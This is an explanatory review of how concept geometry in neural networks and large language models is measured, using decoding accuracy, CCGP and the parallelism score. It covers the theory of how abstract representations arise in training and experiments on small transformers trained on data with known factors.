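# The Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models as Evidence of What They Have Learned

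## What abstract geometry is and how it is measured

A large language model is a neural network that turns text into long lists of numbers and predicts the next piece of text from them. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one per number. The geometry of a concept is how these points lie relative to one another when the inputs have or lack some property, such as being in French or asking for something dangerous. Neuroscientists developed most of the measures of this geometry using brain recordings from monkeys and people, and since about 2023 researchers have looked for similar structure in language models. Much of the interest comes from the hope that this geometry might help show whether a model has learned the concept its developers intended or something else that happened to produce the same answers.

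### Activations, probes and shortcuts

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one input. An experimenter has to choose which layer and token to examine. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (Zeng and Wang, 2026) used activations at the token just before the model's response and left out the first and last layers, to reduce the influence of the incoming token's fixed encoding and of the output step.

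A simple way to look for a concept in activations is a linear probe, a small classifier that multiplies each number in the activation by a weight, adds up the results and compares the sum with a threshold. The probe divides the space with a flat boundary and labels activations on one side "harmful", for example, and those on the other "harmless". A concept direction is even simpler. It is the vector from the average activation without the concept to the average activation with it.

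Suppose developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and nearly every harmful request in the training data names a weapon. Harmfulness is the intended concept. The mention of a weapon is a shortcut, a property that coincides with the intended concept in training but not always elsewhere. A model that detects weapon words and a model that detects harm will give the same answers on this data and on any test set from the same source, so correct answers there don't show which concept a model learned. The two models would differ on a question about storing a hunting rifle safely, or on a request for a poison made from kitchen supplies. A probe trained on the same data has the same problem, since a direction for weapon words would separate the examples just as well. *Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021), a review covering brains and artificial networks, makes the related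 point that two representations can support a task equally well and still have different geometry.

### The monkey experiment

The measures come from an experiment with the same ambiguity. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, showed two monkeys one of four fractal images on each trial. The correct response was to release a button for two of the images and to keep holding it for the other two. A correct response to two of the four images earned a liquid reward. After 50 to 70 trials the rules changed without any signal, and every image that had required a release now required a hold. Each set of rules is a context, and nothing on the screen showed which context was current (the researchers excluded the few trials with a coloured cue).

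The monkeys usually failed on the first image after a switch. They then did better than chance on images they had not yet seen under the new rules, so they were not just relearning the images one at a time. This does not prove that they had a concept of context. As Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge, a large look-up table of trial sequences could produce the same behaviour with no explicit knowledge of context.

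The team examined 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex. Four images under two contexts make eight conditions. For each condition, the neurons' average firing rates define a point in a space with one axis per neuron. There are 35 ways to split the eight points into two groups of four. One split separates the points by context, one by reward and one by correct action. Most of the others have no obvious meaning, which makes them useful for comparison.

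### Decoding accuracy, CCGP and the parallelism score

Decoding accuracy is the usual test of a probe. The researchers trained a linear classifier on some trials from each of the eight conditions and scored it on the rest, so every condition appeared in both training and testing. A high score means that a flat boundary can recover the variable, but little more, because in a space with many dimensions a flat boundary can usually separate eight randomly placed points into any two groups.

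To measure cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP), the experimenter instead trains the classifier on three conditions from each side of the split and tests it on the remaining condition from each side. When the variable is context, for example, the classifier might train on images A, B and C under both sets of rules and be tested on image D. CCGP is the average test accuracy over all sixteen ways to choose the held-out pair, and chance is 0.5. If the points are arranged randomly, CCGP stays near chance no matter how high the decoding accuracy is. Bernardi and colleagues call a variable's representation abstract when its CCGP is reliably higher than that of random arrangements.

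The parallelism score (PS) needs no classifier. It is the cosine similarity between directions for the same concept measured in different conditions. It is 1 if the directions point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. With eight conditions, Bernardi and colleagues matched each of the four conditions on one side of the split with a partner on the other side and drew the vector between the partners. This gave four directions, and they averaged the cosines of the six possible pairs. They repeated this for all 24 possible matchings and kept the highest average, so as not to assume in advance which conditions belong together.

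Keeping the highest of 24 numbers raises the score even when the structure is absent, so the raw value must be compared with a null control, the same measurement on data without that structure. For PS and decoding accuracy, the team shuffled the condition labels across trials. For CCGP, they used a more demanding control, moving the eight cluster centres to random positions while keeping the spread of trials around each centre. Scores that pass such controls can still be far below 1. In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) calculated PS from brain scans of people following 64 combinations of logical, sensory and motor rules. In the regions that beat the shuffled labels, PS was 0.22 for logical rules, 0.15 for sensory rules and 0.29 for motor rules. These regions were a subset of those where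 ordinary decoding could recover the rule.

In practice, decoding accuracy and CCGP can differ widely. In the monkeys' dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, just after an image appeared, a classifier could decode context with an accuracy of about 0.9, but CCGP for context was at chance. The difference is easier to interpret in an artificial network, because the experimenters know what they trained it to do. Bernardi and colleagues trained a small network to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. A linear classifier could then decode all 35 splits of the digits almost perfectly from the last hidden layer. Only the two splits the network had learned to report had a CCGP above the random control, so decoding accuracy alone would have wrongly suggested that the network had learned the other 33 as concepts too.

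The link to behaviour is less secure. CCGP for context fell significantly on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, whereas decoding accuracy did not fall significantly. However, the average drops in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex were nearly the same size, 0.069 for CCGP and 0.063 for decoding. The uncertainty on the decoding figure was about three times as large. The data fit the idea that errors go specifically with a loss of abstract geometry, but they hardly rule out a general loss of information about context.

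Hristos Courellis and colleagues applied the method to people in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024). Their summary, *The shape of our thoughts*, describes recordings from more than 3,000 neurons in six brain areas of 17 epilepsy patients, who already had electrodes implanted for medical monitoring. The patients learned whether to respond left or right to each image, and a hidden context again determined the correct answers. When patients inferred correctly, the hippocampus represented context abstractly, and none of the other areas did. This representation appeared whether patients had worked out the rules themselves or heard them from the experimenters. In a statement carried by Medical Xpress (2024), co-author Ueli Rutishauser called this the first direct demonstration that the human hippocampus is involved in learning abstract knowledge.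 The result is still a correlation between geometry and success. Showing that the geometry affects behaviour would require deliberately changing the activity or the training and checking whether behaviour changes. Such an intervention is very hard in patients but fairly easy in a language model.

Another limit applies to models as well as neurons. The held-out conditions are new to the classifier, but the monkeys had encountered all of them many times, and Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge assuming that novelty to the classifier is a fair proxy for novelty to the animal. The choice of conditions also matters. If weapon words accompany harm in every condition, a probe for weapon words will generalize across conditions, and high CCGP won't show which of the two the model tracks. The test can distinguish a shortcut from the intended concept only if the two differ in at least one held-out condition.

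### Shape and colour: a worked example

Four kinds of object are enough to show what PS depends on: red squares, red circles, blue squares and blue circles. Yang, Saxe and Latham build their theory on this case in *How are linear representations learned?* (2026), where they call PS the abstraction score. The average activations for the four kinds can always be written as an overall mean plus three components. The shape component changes sign between squares and circles, and the colour component changes sign between red and blue. The interaction component has one sign for red squares and blue circles and the opposite sign for red circles and blue squares.

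Take a shape component of length 1, a colour component of length 1 and an interaction component of length 0.5, all at right angles to one another. Leaving out the overall mean, the four averages are:

| Object | Shape axis | Colour axis | Interaction axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Red circle | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Blue square | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |

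Subtracting red circle from red square gives the shape direction among red objects, (2, 0, 1). Among blue objects it is (2, 0, −1). The colour component has cancelled out, so its length makes no difference. The dot product of the two directions is 4 − 1 = 3, each has length √5, and the cosine is therefore 3/5. In general, for a shape component of length S and an interaction component of length I at right angles to it,

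PS = (S² − I²) / (S² + I²),

which here is (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.6, or an angle of about 53 degrees. With no interaction component PS is 1. This is the exact form of what researchers call the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model encodes a concept as one consistent direction. The familiar example is that the step from "queen" to "king" runs parallel to the step from "woman" to "man". When the interaction component is as long as the shape component, PS is 0, and when it is longer still, PS turns negative: the direction that means "square" among red objects leans towards "circle" among blue ones.

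Scores from different papers may not be comparable, because papers can define the score differently. Yang and colleagues fix the pairing in advance, red with red and blue with blue, whereas Bernardi and colleagues use the pairing with the highest cosine. The two definitions agree for the numbers above, because pairing each red object with a blue one of the other shape gives a cosine of 0. If the colour component were only 0.2, that pairing would give 0.92, so the same four points would score 0.6 by the first definition and 0.92 by the second.

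### From parallelism to probe errors

Suppose a probe learns shape from red objects only and then has to classify blue ones. Yang and colleagues derive an approximate law for how often it goes wrong:

error ≈ Φ(−(d/2) × PS).

Φ is the normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve lying below a given value. The number d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, divided by the standard deviation within each class along the probe's direction. Measured along the red direction, the distance between the two blue averages is PS times their true distance. Each average is therefore (d/2) × PS standard deviations from the midpoint, and the probe misclassifies an object when random variation puts it on the wrong side of that midpoint.

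| PS | Error at d = 2 | Error at d = 4 | Error at d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 12% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 16% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| −0.5 | 69% | 84% | 98% |

At d = 4, a fall in PS from 1 to 0.5 raises the error from about 2% to 16%, and at PS 0 the probe does no better than chance. PS and CCGP can disagree because transfer also depends on how far apart the classes are, as the columns show. A concept with PS 0.5 transfers as well as a perfectly parallel one whose classes are half as far apart. When PS is negative, wider separation increases the error.

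The law closely matched the measured errors when Yang and colleagues trained a network on synthetic data. It assumes that the probe's scores within each class follow a bell curve and, more importantly, that the scores have been re-centred on the midpoint of the blue objects. An ordinary probe keeps the threshold it learned on red ones. If red circles sit at −1 and red squares at +1 along the shape axis, and a change to blue shifts everything by +3 along that axis, then blue circles land at 2 and blue squares at 4. The two shape directions are parallel, so PS is 1, but the probe classifies every blue object as a square. Bernardi and colleagues give this as one reason why high parallelism does not guarantee high CCGP. The four points may form a slanted parallelogram, while good transfer needs something closer to a rectangle. Re-centring fixes this, but finding the midpoint requires data from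 the new condition.

### Parallel, orthogonal and hierarchical are different claims

Parallelism and orthogonality are different properties, though people often treat them as one. A single concept's direction is parallel across conditions if, for example, shape points the same way in red and in blue. Two concepts are orthogonal if their directions, such as those for shape and colour, are at right angles. In the parallelogram, shape is parallel across colours but not orthogonal to colour. Concepts can also be orthogonal without being parallel across conditions. Lengthening the interaction component in the worked example to 1 leaves the average shape and colour directions exactly orthogonal, but PS is 0 and a probe for shape will not transfer.

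Orthogonality is also easier to find, since random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. A factored representation is a stricter condition, in which each independent variable has its own low-dimensional subspace and the variables' contributions add. For the monkeys' eight conditions, that would put the points at the corners of a box. Bernardi and colleagues generated artificial data with this geometry, tuned to give the same CCGP as the real neurons for context, reward and action. A linear classifier could separate the 35 splits better in the real recordings than in any of the artificial sets. So the real geometry was abstract enough for probes to transfer, but the box was distorted by interaction components that also encoded particular combinations of the variables.

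A claim about hierarchy is about categories inside other categories. One such claim is that the vector separating dogs from cats is at right angles to the vector separating animals from everything else. This doesn't follow from parallelism across conditions, or from a right angle between two unrelated concepts such as shape and colour.

All of these measures represent a concept as a difference between two values. They can be extended to concepts with several unordered values by comparing the values in pairs. Ito and colleagues had four rules of each type, so they calculated PS for every pair of rules and averaged the results. Cyclic concepts are harder to handle because they don't fit on a line. Compass headings run from 0 to 359 degrees and back to 0, so any code that lays them out along a single direction puts two neighbouring headings at opposite ends. Chung and Abbott describe work that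 found a ring, which needs at least two dimensions, in the activity of the neurons that track where a mammal's head is pointing. Measuring the geometry of such a concept would require comparing whole subspaces.

### Rich and lazy learning

How useful a geometric measurement is as evidence of learning depends on how much training changed the network's internal features. Training reshapes these features in rich learning but leaves them almost unchanged in lazy learning, where the network fits its task mainly by adjusting how the final step combines them. Small initial random weights favour rich learning, and large ones favour lazy learning. Yang and colleagues show that in a wide layer with random weights, the activations have roughly the same geometry as the inputs. So if squares and circles differ consistently in the raw data, an untrained network will have a high PS for shape, and so will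 one that learned lazily. An untrained copy of the model is therefore among the more informative null controls.

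## Theory of how abstract geometry arises in training

Most theories of concept geometry concern networks far simpler than a language model, because researchers can solve the equations of learning only for simple networks. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyzes one of the simplest, a deep linear network, which multiplies its input by one matrix of weights and then by a second, with no other operation in between. A single matrix could compute anything these two can, but using two changes the course of learning, because the size of each matrix scales the corrections that training makes to the other.

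### Why networks learn strong patterns first

Saxe and colleagues give the network an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and train it to output the item's properties, such as being able to move or having petals. They split the correlations between items and properties into modes, each of which links a set of items with a set of properties that tend to go together. One mode separates the two animals from the two plants, another the canary from the salmon, and a third the oak from the rose. Each mode has a strength, s, which measures how much of the training data the mode explains. The animal–plant mode is the strongest of these three.

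If a is the amount of a mode that the network has learned so far, it grows as

da/dt = (2/τ) × a × (s − a),

where τ sets the pace of training. Growth is slow while a is near zero, then speeds up, and stops at a = s. Going from a small starting value ε to within ε of s takes about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε). For ε = 0.01, a mode of strength 2 takes 2.6τ and a mode of strength 1 takes 4.6τ. With a single matrix the times would be 5.3τ and 4.6τ, so the network would learn both modes at nearly the same time.

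Saxe and colleagues also generated data with properties that mutate along the branches of an evolutionary tree. Broader distinctions have stronger modes in this data, so the network separates animals from plants first, then birds from fish, and individual species last. Between stages, it makes characteristic mistakes. For example, it tends to predict for a while that a salmon can fly, because it has learned to treat the salmon as an animal but not yet as a fish. Another line of theory derives hierarchy in language models from how often words occur together.

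The strength of a mode depends on the training data, not on what the developers intended. Properties that always occur together belong to the same mode, and the network learns them together. If harm and weapon words always occurred together, they would form one mode, and training on that data would never separate them.

### Next-token prediction

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that the objective of predicting the next token itself pushes concept directions to align. In their simplified picture of language, a set of hidden yes-or-no concepts determines each token. A context fixes some of the concepts and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen". The network has one vector f for each context and one vector g for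 each token, and it gives each token a probability proportional to exp(f · g).

Under this rule, the logarithm of the odds of "king" against "queen" is f · (g(king) − g(queen)). If gender is independent of every other concept, the odds of male against female are the same for royalty as for everyone else in every context that leaves gender open. In a network that has learned these odds, king − queen and man − woman must have the same dot product with every such context vector. The two differences are therefore equal within the space spanned by those context vectors.

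Real concepts are rarely independent, so Jiang and colleagues also consider contexts that rule something out. After a context that fixes gender as female, the probability of "king" should be zero. An exponential never reaches zero, so gradient descent (which repeatedly adjusts weights slightly to reduce error) keeps lengthening the difference between male and female tokens. Earlier work on gradient descent showed that, as it lengthens, such a difference settles on the direction that separates the two sets of contexts by the widest margin. Every pair of tokens that differs only in gender ends up with that direction, so the cosine between any two such differences tends to 1.

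Jiang and colleagues prove this only for a small part of the training problem, in which each context fixes a single concept and leaves the rest open. In their simulations with three to seven concepts that depended on one another at random, average cosines were still 0.97 or higher. In Meta's language model LLaMA-2, differences for the same concept were more aligned than differences for different concepts, but less so than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an abstract concept may need more than one dimension. Their f and g are tables with a free entry for each context and token, so the argument applies to the final step of a language model, where activations meet token vectors, and not to the middle layers.

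### When perfect abstraction is optimal

Researchers can prove more when the network is trained to output each concept. *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks* (Wang, Johnston and Fusi, 2025) studies a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into 0. The network receives inputs that don't resemble one another and must output several yes-or-no labels, such as whether a digit is odd and whether it is large. Training minimizes the squared error plus a small penalty on the size of the weights. The paper proves that every solution that minimizes this total has a parallelism score (PS) of exactly 1. This holds for any number of labels, as long as all combinations of labels are equally common and the hidden layer has at least two units per label.

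For the digits, the best network has only four types of hidden unit, one each for odd, even, large and small digits. Changing an even digit to an odd one switches off the "even" units and switches on the "odd" ones, whatever the digit's size, so PS is 1. A network could instead have a separate unit for each combination, such as "odd and large". Changing even to odd would then involve different units for large and small digits, and PS would be 0. A linear readout could still report both labels perfectly, which is why Wang and colleagues stress that good performance does not guarantee high PS. The penalty on weights determines which arrangement is best. With one example of each combination, and both arrangements fitting the labels exactly with weights scaled to minimize the penalty, the first arrangement's penalty is about 13% lower.

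The proof also covers inputs that already partly resemble the labels. It does not hold when the inputs vary more strongly in ways unrelated to the labels, for instance if odd large digits looked much like even small ones.

In that theorem the labels are the concepts. Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-Task Learning*, relax this requirement by using labels that cut across the concepts. They place random lines through a space of hidden factors, and the network has to estimate the probability that a noisy input lies on a given side of each line. The correct probability depends on how far the input is from the line, and enough such distances fix its position. They proved that any optimal classifier must encode the hidden factors if there are at least as many lines as factors and the lines face in enough different directions. With an S-shaped output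 function, a linear map can then approximately recover the factors. The noise is necessary because without it every probability would be 0 or 1, whatever the distance. Recurrent networks and small transformers modelled on GPT-2 developed such encodings when Vafidis and colleagues trained them on these tasks.

### The law of final abstraction

Both theorems describe a network that has already reached the optimum. They don't explain how PS changes during training, or why measured values are often well below 1. Yang and colleagues address both questions using the red and blue squares and circles from the earlier example. They start with a linear network with one hidden layer, and allow the same three components in its inputs, hidden activations and targets (the outputs it should learn to give).

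For the concept of shape, they call the shape component the signal mode and the interaction component the noise mode. "Noise" here does not mean random variation, since the interaction is a consistent difference between particular combinations. The noise ratio ν is the strength of the interaction component divided by the strength of the shape component, where strength means squared length. The earlier formula for PS becomes

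PS = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν).

The inputs have a noise ratio ν_x and the targets a noise ratio ν_y. ν_y is 0 if the targets list shape and colour separately, and above 0 if they also include something that depends on the combination, such as a special name for red squares. Yang and colleagues note that ν_y can be considerable in next-token prediction, because each target is one sample from the possible continuations.

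Let λ be the strength of a mode in the hidden layer, and λ_x and λ_y its strengths in the inputs and targets. Each mode then grows separately:

dλ/dt = 2γ × λ × λ_x × λ_y / (1 + γλ)².

The constant γ is larger when the penalty on the output weights is smaller. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1 and the mode grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to λ_x × λ_y. This is again the rule that strong modes come first. Once λ is large, the denominator slows the growth, and λ increases in proportion to the square root of λ_x × λ_y × t. The ratio of the interaction mode to the shape mode therefore settles at √(ν_x × ν_y), and the final abstraction is

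PS = (1 − √(ν_x ν_y)) / (1 + √(ν_x ν_y)).

If ν_x = 0.25 and ν_y = 0.04, the inputs have a PS of 0.75/1.25 = 0.60, and the targets have a PS of 0.96/1.04, or about 0.92. The square root of 0.25 × 0.04 is 0.1, so the hidden layer's final PS is 0.9/1.1, or about 0.82. If either the inputs or the targets have no interaction component, the final PS is 1. Wang and colleagues studied the case where the targets have none, and the two theories agree there.

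### Depth

With more hidden layers, the targets have more influence on the last one. For L hidden layers, the final noise ratio in the last layer is

ν = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

With one hidden layer this is the square root from before. With three, the worked case gives 0.25^(1/4) × 0.04^(3/4) = 0.063, and a PS of about 0.88. Very deep networks approach the targets' own value of 0.92. Inside a single network, PS moves in steps from the inputs' value towards that of the last layer:

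| Stage of a network with three hidden layers | Final PS |
|---|---|
| Inputs | 0.60 |
| Hidden layer 1 | 0.73 |
| Hidden layer 2 | 0.82 |
| Hidden layer 3 | 0.88 |
| Targets | 0.92 |

Depth helps here only because the targets are cleaner than the inputs. If ν_y were larger than ν_x, each extra layer would lower the final PS. The derivation also assumes that each mode grows by the same factor in every layer.

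### A long but temporary stay near perfect abstraction

The size of the initial weights does not appear in the law of final abstraction, but it does affect how abstraction changes during training. In the worked case, ν_x × ν_y is 0.01, so the interaction mode at first grows 100 times more slowly than the shape mode. If both start tiny, the shape mode becomes large while the interaction mode is still negligible, and PS comes close to 1. The interaction mode catches up much later, and PS falls to 0.82. If both modes start large, the exponential phase is already over, so the shape mode never gets far ahead.

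The peaks below come from solving Yang and colleagues' equations for this case, with a hidden layer that starts at the inputs' PS of 0.60. The starting strength is γ times that of the shape mode.

| Starting strength | Highest PS during training | Final PS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

The theory links rich learning to abstraction in this way. In the rich limit, where initial weights are very small, the peak in PS approaches a perfect 1, while in the lazy limit PS never exceeds its final value. Yang and colleagues prove both results for data in which ν_x × ν_y is below 1 and PS starts below its final value. They also prove that the time PS spends near 1 grows without limit as the initial weights shrink, by roughly the same amount for each tenfold reduction. Over any fixed length of training, a rich enough network would therefore look permanently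 abstract even if its final PS were low.

In these equations, the shape mode never weakens, even when PS falls late in training. PS falls because the network is also learning the particular combinations. A probe for shape may therefore transfer less well, even though the network separates squares from circles more widely than before.

The early PS peak depends partly on Yang and colleagues' assumption that the readout, the last set of weights, is always optimal for the current hidden layer. They compared this version with ordinary training, in which both sets of weights learn at the same rate. The two differed early but came close together later, and the peak appeared in the version with the ideal readout. Better evidence for a rise and fall comes from a small convolutional network that they trained in the usual way on images of coloured shapes. Its PS rose, then fell and levelled off well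 below 1.

### How nonlinearities weaken abstraction

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function to each hidden unit. Consider a unit whose value before that function, its preactivation, is 2 for red squares, 0 for red circles, 0 for blue squares and −2 for blue circles. The preactivation is 2 higher for squares than for circles in both colours. A ReLU creates an interaction between shape and colour by turning the −2 into 0, which leaves the difference at 2 for red objects but reduces it to 0 for blue ones.

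Yang and colleagues prove a general version for very wide hidden layers, in which the nonlinearity multiplies PS by a factor between 0 and 1. The proof covers ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of removing them) and erf, an S-shaped function. The drop in PS can be large. Suppose the units mix two equally strong concepts at random, with perfect parallelism before the nonlinearity, no overall mean and no variation within each kind of object. Their formula for ReLU then gives a PS of 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47. Erf would leave the same arrangement at 1 because it treats positive and negative numbers symmetrically.

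This result and the perfect PS that Wang and colleagues found after a ReLU apply to different kinds of units, which explains their apparent conflict. At Wang and colleagues' optimum, each unit responds to one concept and its preactivation is never negative, so the ReLU changes nothing. Yang and colleagues assume that preactivations follow a bell curve across units, which rules out such specialized units. Their law of attenuation describes layers in which most units mix concepts.

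Nonlinearities also affect where training ends. With weak regularization, erf networks roughly follow the linear law, whereas ReLU networks depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. With perfectly clean targets, a linear network reaches a PS of 1 from any inputs. Under further symmetry assumptions, the preactivations of a ReLU network reach a PS of 1 only if ν_x is at most 1. Beyond that point PS falls, and it approaches −1 when the interaction dominates the inputs. Wang and colleagues' theorem requires much the same condition, that the part of the inputs that matches the labels be at least as strong as the rest. The two groups used quite different mathematics, which makes their agreement reassuring.

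### Tests in larger networks

Yang and colleagues first tested the theory on small ResNets, image networks that add each block's output to a running total, as transformers do. The images showed red or blue cubes and spheres, with random variation in size, orientation and the colours of the floor and walls. Over 20 training runs per setting, the highest PS for shape fell as the initial weights got larger. In the last layer, final PS rose as the number of blocks went from two to eight, and in the eight-block network it rose from early layers to late ones. Although these networks break most of the linear theory's assumptions, all three trends go in the direction it predicts. The results do not show that it also predicts the size of the effects.

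The attenuation law suggests that removing a nonlinearity from a pretrained model should raise PS. Yang and colleagues tested this in DINOv3, an image model from Meta, by replacing the nonlinear function in one block at a time with a function that returns its input unchanged. PS for shape rose or stayed the same in every layer.

They then tested Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google with 35 blocks. The concepts were 18 translation directions, such as English to Spanish, each with 80 pairs of common words. For each pair, they subtracted one word's activation from the other's in the final residual stream, and they scored each concept by the average cosine between its differences. Removing the nonlinear part of the last block's feed-forward layer raised the score for all 18 concepts, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. For each concept, they also trained a probe on 40 of the pairs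 to tell the two languages apart and tested it on the other 40. The removal raised average probe accuracy from 94.4% to 95.3%. Accuracy held steady or improved for 17 concepts and fell from 85.0% to 83.8% for the one between French and Spanish.

A score of 0.2 is compatible with 94% accuracy because the score compares differences between individual word pairs, and much of each difference is specific to its words. Averaging removes most of that word-specific part. If all the differences had the same length and an average cosine of 0.207, the average of 40 of them would have a cosine of about 0.91 with the average of another 40. A probe effectively does this averaging, so it had little room to improve.

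The rise in all 18 concepts is good evidence that the nonlinearity was lowering the score in that block. It is weaker evidence for the mechanism in the proof, because any change that reduced word-specific content would also raise the cosine. An unrelated change of similar size to the same block would be a useful control. The practical gain is small, at one percentage point of accuracy.

### Rich learning and the choice between a relation and a statistic

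The results so far concern how a network arranges a concept it has learned, but richness may also affect which solution it learns. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, trained a network with one hidden layer to judge whether two objects were the same or different. Each object, or symbol, was a list of d random numbers. The network was trained on a limited set of symbols and tested on new ones, so memorizing the training symbols did not help. One setting controlled how much the hidden features changed during training.

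In the rich networks, the hidden units learned to weight the two objects either identically or with opposite signs. A unit with opposite signs subtracts one object from the other, so its input is zero whenever the two are the same, whatever the symbol. Tong and Pehlevan's approximate formula predicts about 97% accuracy on new symbols after training on only five, regardless of d. The lazy networks could not reshape their units in this way, so they relied on statistical differences between the two kinds of input. For example, the sum of all the numbers varies more when both objects are identical. In the worst case, the number of training symbols this requires grows with the square of d. Simulations agreed with both predictions.

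The pattern mostly held for images too. Rich networks needed fewer examples to judge whether two patterns of dots matched, or whether two shapes were the same after rotation. The exception was a harder task, in which the network had to decide whether two photographs belonged to the same category when the categories were absent from training. More richness generally helped there too, but the richest network did worst. Tong and Pehlevan suspect that it overfitted the limited set of images.

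This is the closest the theory comes to contrasting an intended concept with a shortcut, but the match is loose. Tong and Pehlevan looked for structure in the weights and did not measure PS, so their study does not link parallel directions to learning the right relation. Their training data also favored that relation, because the lazy networks' statistic was an inefficient guide to sameness and no other property perfectly matched the correct answers. These results do not imply that a rich network would avoid a property that did match them. By the rule of Saxe and colleagues, the network would learn whichever mode was stronger.

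### What remains unproved about transformers

Yang and colleagues derived their exact trajectories for two binary concepts in a linear network. They assumed that all four kinds of object are equally common and that the shape, colour and interaction components are at right angles. This symmetry lets each mode grow independently. A language model has many concepts, most of them correlated and some with more than two values. The restriction to two concepts may be the least serious of these differences, since the result of Wang and colleagues holds for any number of labels. Correlation is a bigger problem, because the modes would no longer grow independently.

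The architecture differs as well. A transformer has attention, which moves information between tokens, and many nonlinear layers that all learn at once. Yang and colleagues solved the nonlinear case only for a single, very wide hidden layer. They also used squared error, whereas language models learn from the probability they assign to the next token. Jiang and colleagues study that objective, but with tables of vectors instead of a network. The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues applies to any architecture, including transformers, but only once the model gives optimal answers on a suitable set of tasks. It doesn't show that training produces such a model. ν_x and ν_y are also harder to measure in a body of text than in a set of coloured shapes, so for a real language model the laws suggest whether PS should rise or fall but don't give a value to check.

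The assumption of equal frequencies matters most for shortcuts. When a shortcut nearly always accompanies the intended concept in training, some of the four combinations are rare or missing, such as harmless requests that mention a weapon. The theorems of Wang and colleagues and the laws of Yang and colleagues both require all four combinations to be equally frequent, so they don't establish what geometry training produces when the shortcut and the concept nearly always occur together.

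## Small transformers trained on data with known factors

The theorems above do not cover a transformer that learns only by predicting the next token, without concept labels. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied this case with training data built from five hidden variables of their own design, so they knew in advance which variables a model ought to find and how these were related.

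### The predictive vector

Each hidden variable, or factor, is a small random process that emits a symbol and can change state at each step. Three of the factors follow a process called Mess3, which has three states. It stays in the same state 70% of the time and emits the symbol matching its state 60% of the time, so a single symbol gives only partial evidence of the state. The other two factors follow Bloch Walk, a process from quantum physics whose state is a point in a disc and which emits one of four symbols.

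Shai and colleagues combined the five symbols at each step into a single token. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 combinations, and a marker for the start of a sequence brings the vocabulary to 433. The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, with nothing to indicate that the token combines five symbols, so it can learn the factors only from the statistics of which tokens follow which.

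An ideal predictor needs to remember only what the past reveals about the future, which Shai and colleagues call the predictive vector. For a Mess3 factor, this vector lists the current probability of each state, such as (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). The three probabilities add up to 1, so two of them determine the third, and all possible vectors lie in a flat triangle. In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024), Shai and four other researchers had earlier trained a transformer on Mess3 alone. A linear projection of its final residual stream reproduced the fractal pattern that the predictive vectors form inside the triangle.

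### Dimensions that multiply and dimensions that add

When the data has several factors, a model could store its predictions as a joint code, which holds a probability for every combination of the factors' states. It could instead use a factored code, which holds a separate predictive vector for each factor in its own subspace, at right angles to the others.

Suppose there are two factors, each on or off, with probabilities p and q of being on. The joint code holds four probabilities: pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q). They add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. One dimension follows p, another follows q, and the third follows the product (2p − 1)(2q − 1). This product is an interaction component, like the one between shape and colour. The factored code leaves it out and keeps only p and q.

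In general, factors with d₁, d₂, …, d_N dimensions need

d₁ × d₂ × … × d_N − 1

dimensions in a joint code, but only

(d₁ − 1) + (d₂ − 1) + … + (d_N − 1)

in a factored one. All five of Shai and colleagues' factors have three dimensions, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 against 5 × 2 = 10.

| Three-dimensional factors | Joint code | Factored code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | 26 | 6 |
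| 5 | 242 | 10 |
| 10 | 59,048 | 20 |

With five factors, the 232 extra dimensions of the joint code all represent interactions, 40 between pairs of factors and 192 among three or more.

Leaving out the interactions loses nothing if the factors are conditionally independent, meaning that a model can update its prediction for each factor separately after seeing a token. The probability of any combination is the product of the separate probabilities. Conditionally independent factors may still influence one another. For example, one factor's behaviour can depend on the symbol another has just emitted, because the token reveals that symbol.

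### What the trained transformers learned

The main model had four layers and a residual stream 120 numbers wide, and was trained on sequences of eight tokens. That stream is too narrow for the joint code, which needs about 135 dimensions for 95% of its variance, so this model alone would be weak evidence of a bias towards factoring. But Shai and colleagues also trained models up to 480 wide, which could have held all 242 dimensions of the joint code, and these favoured the factored code too.

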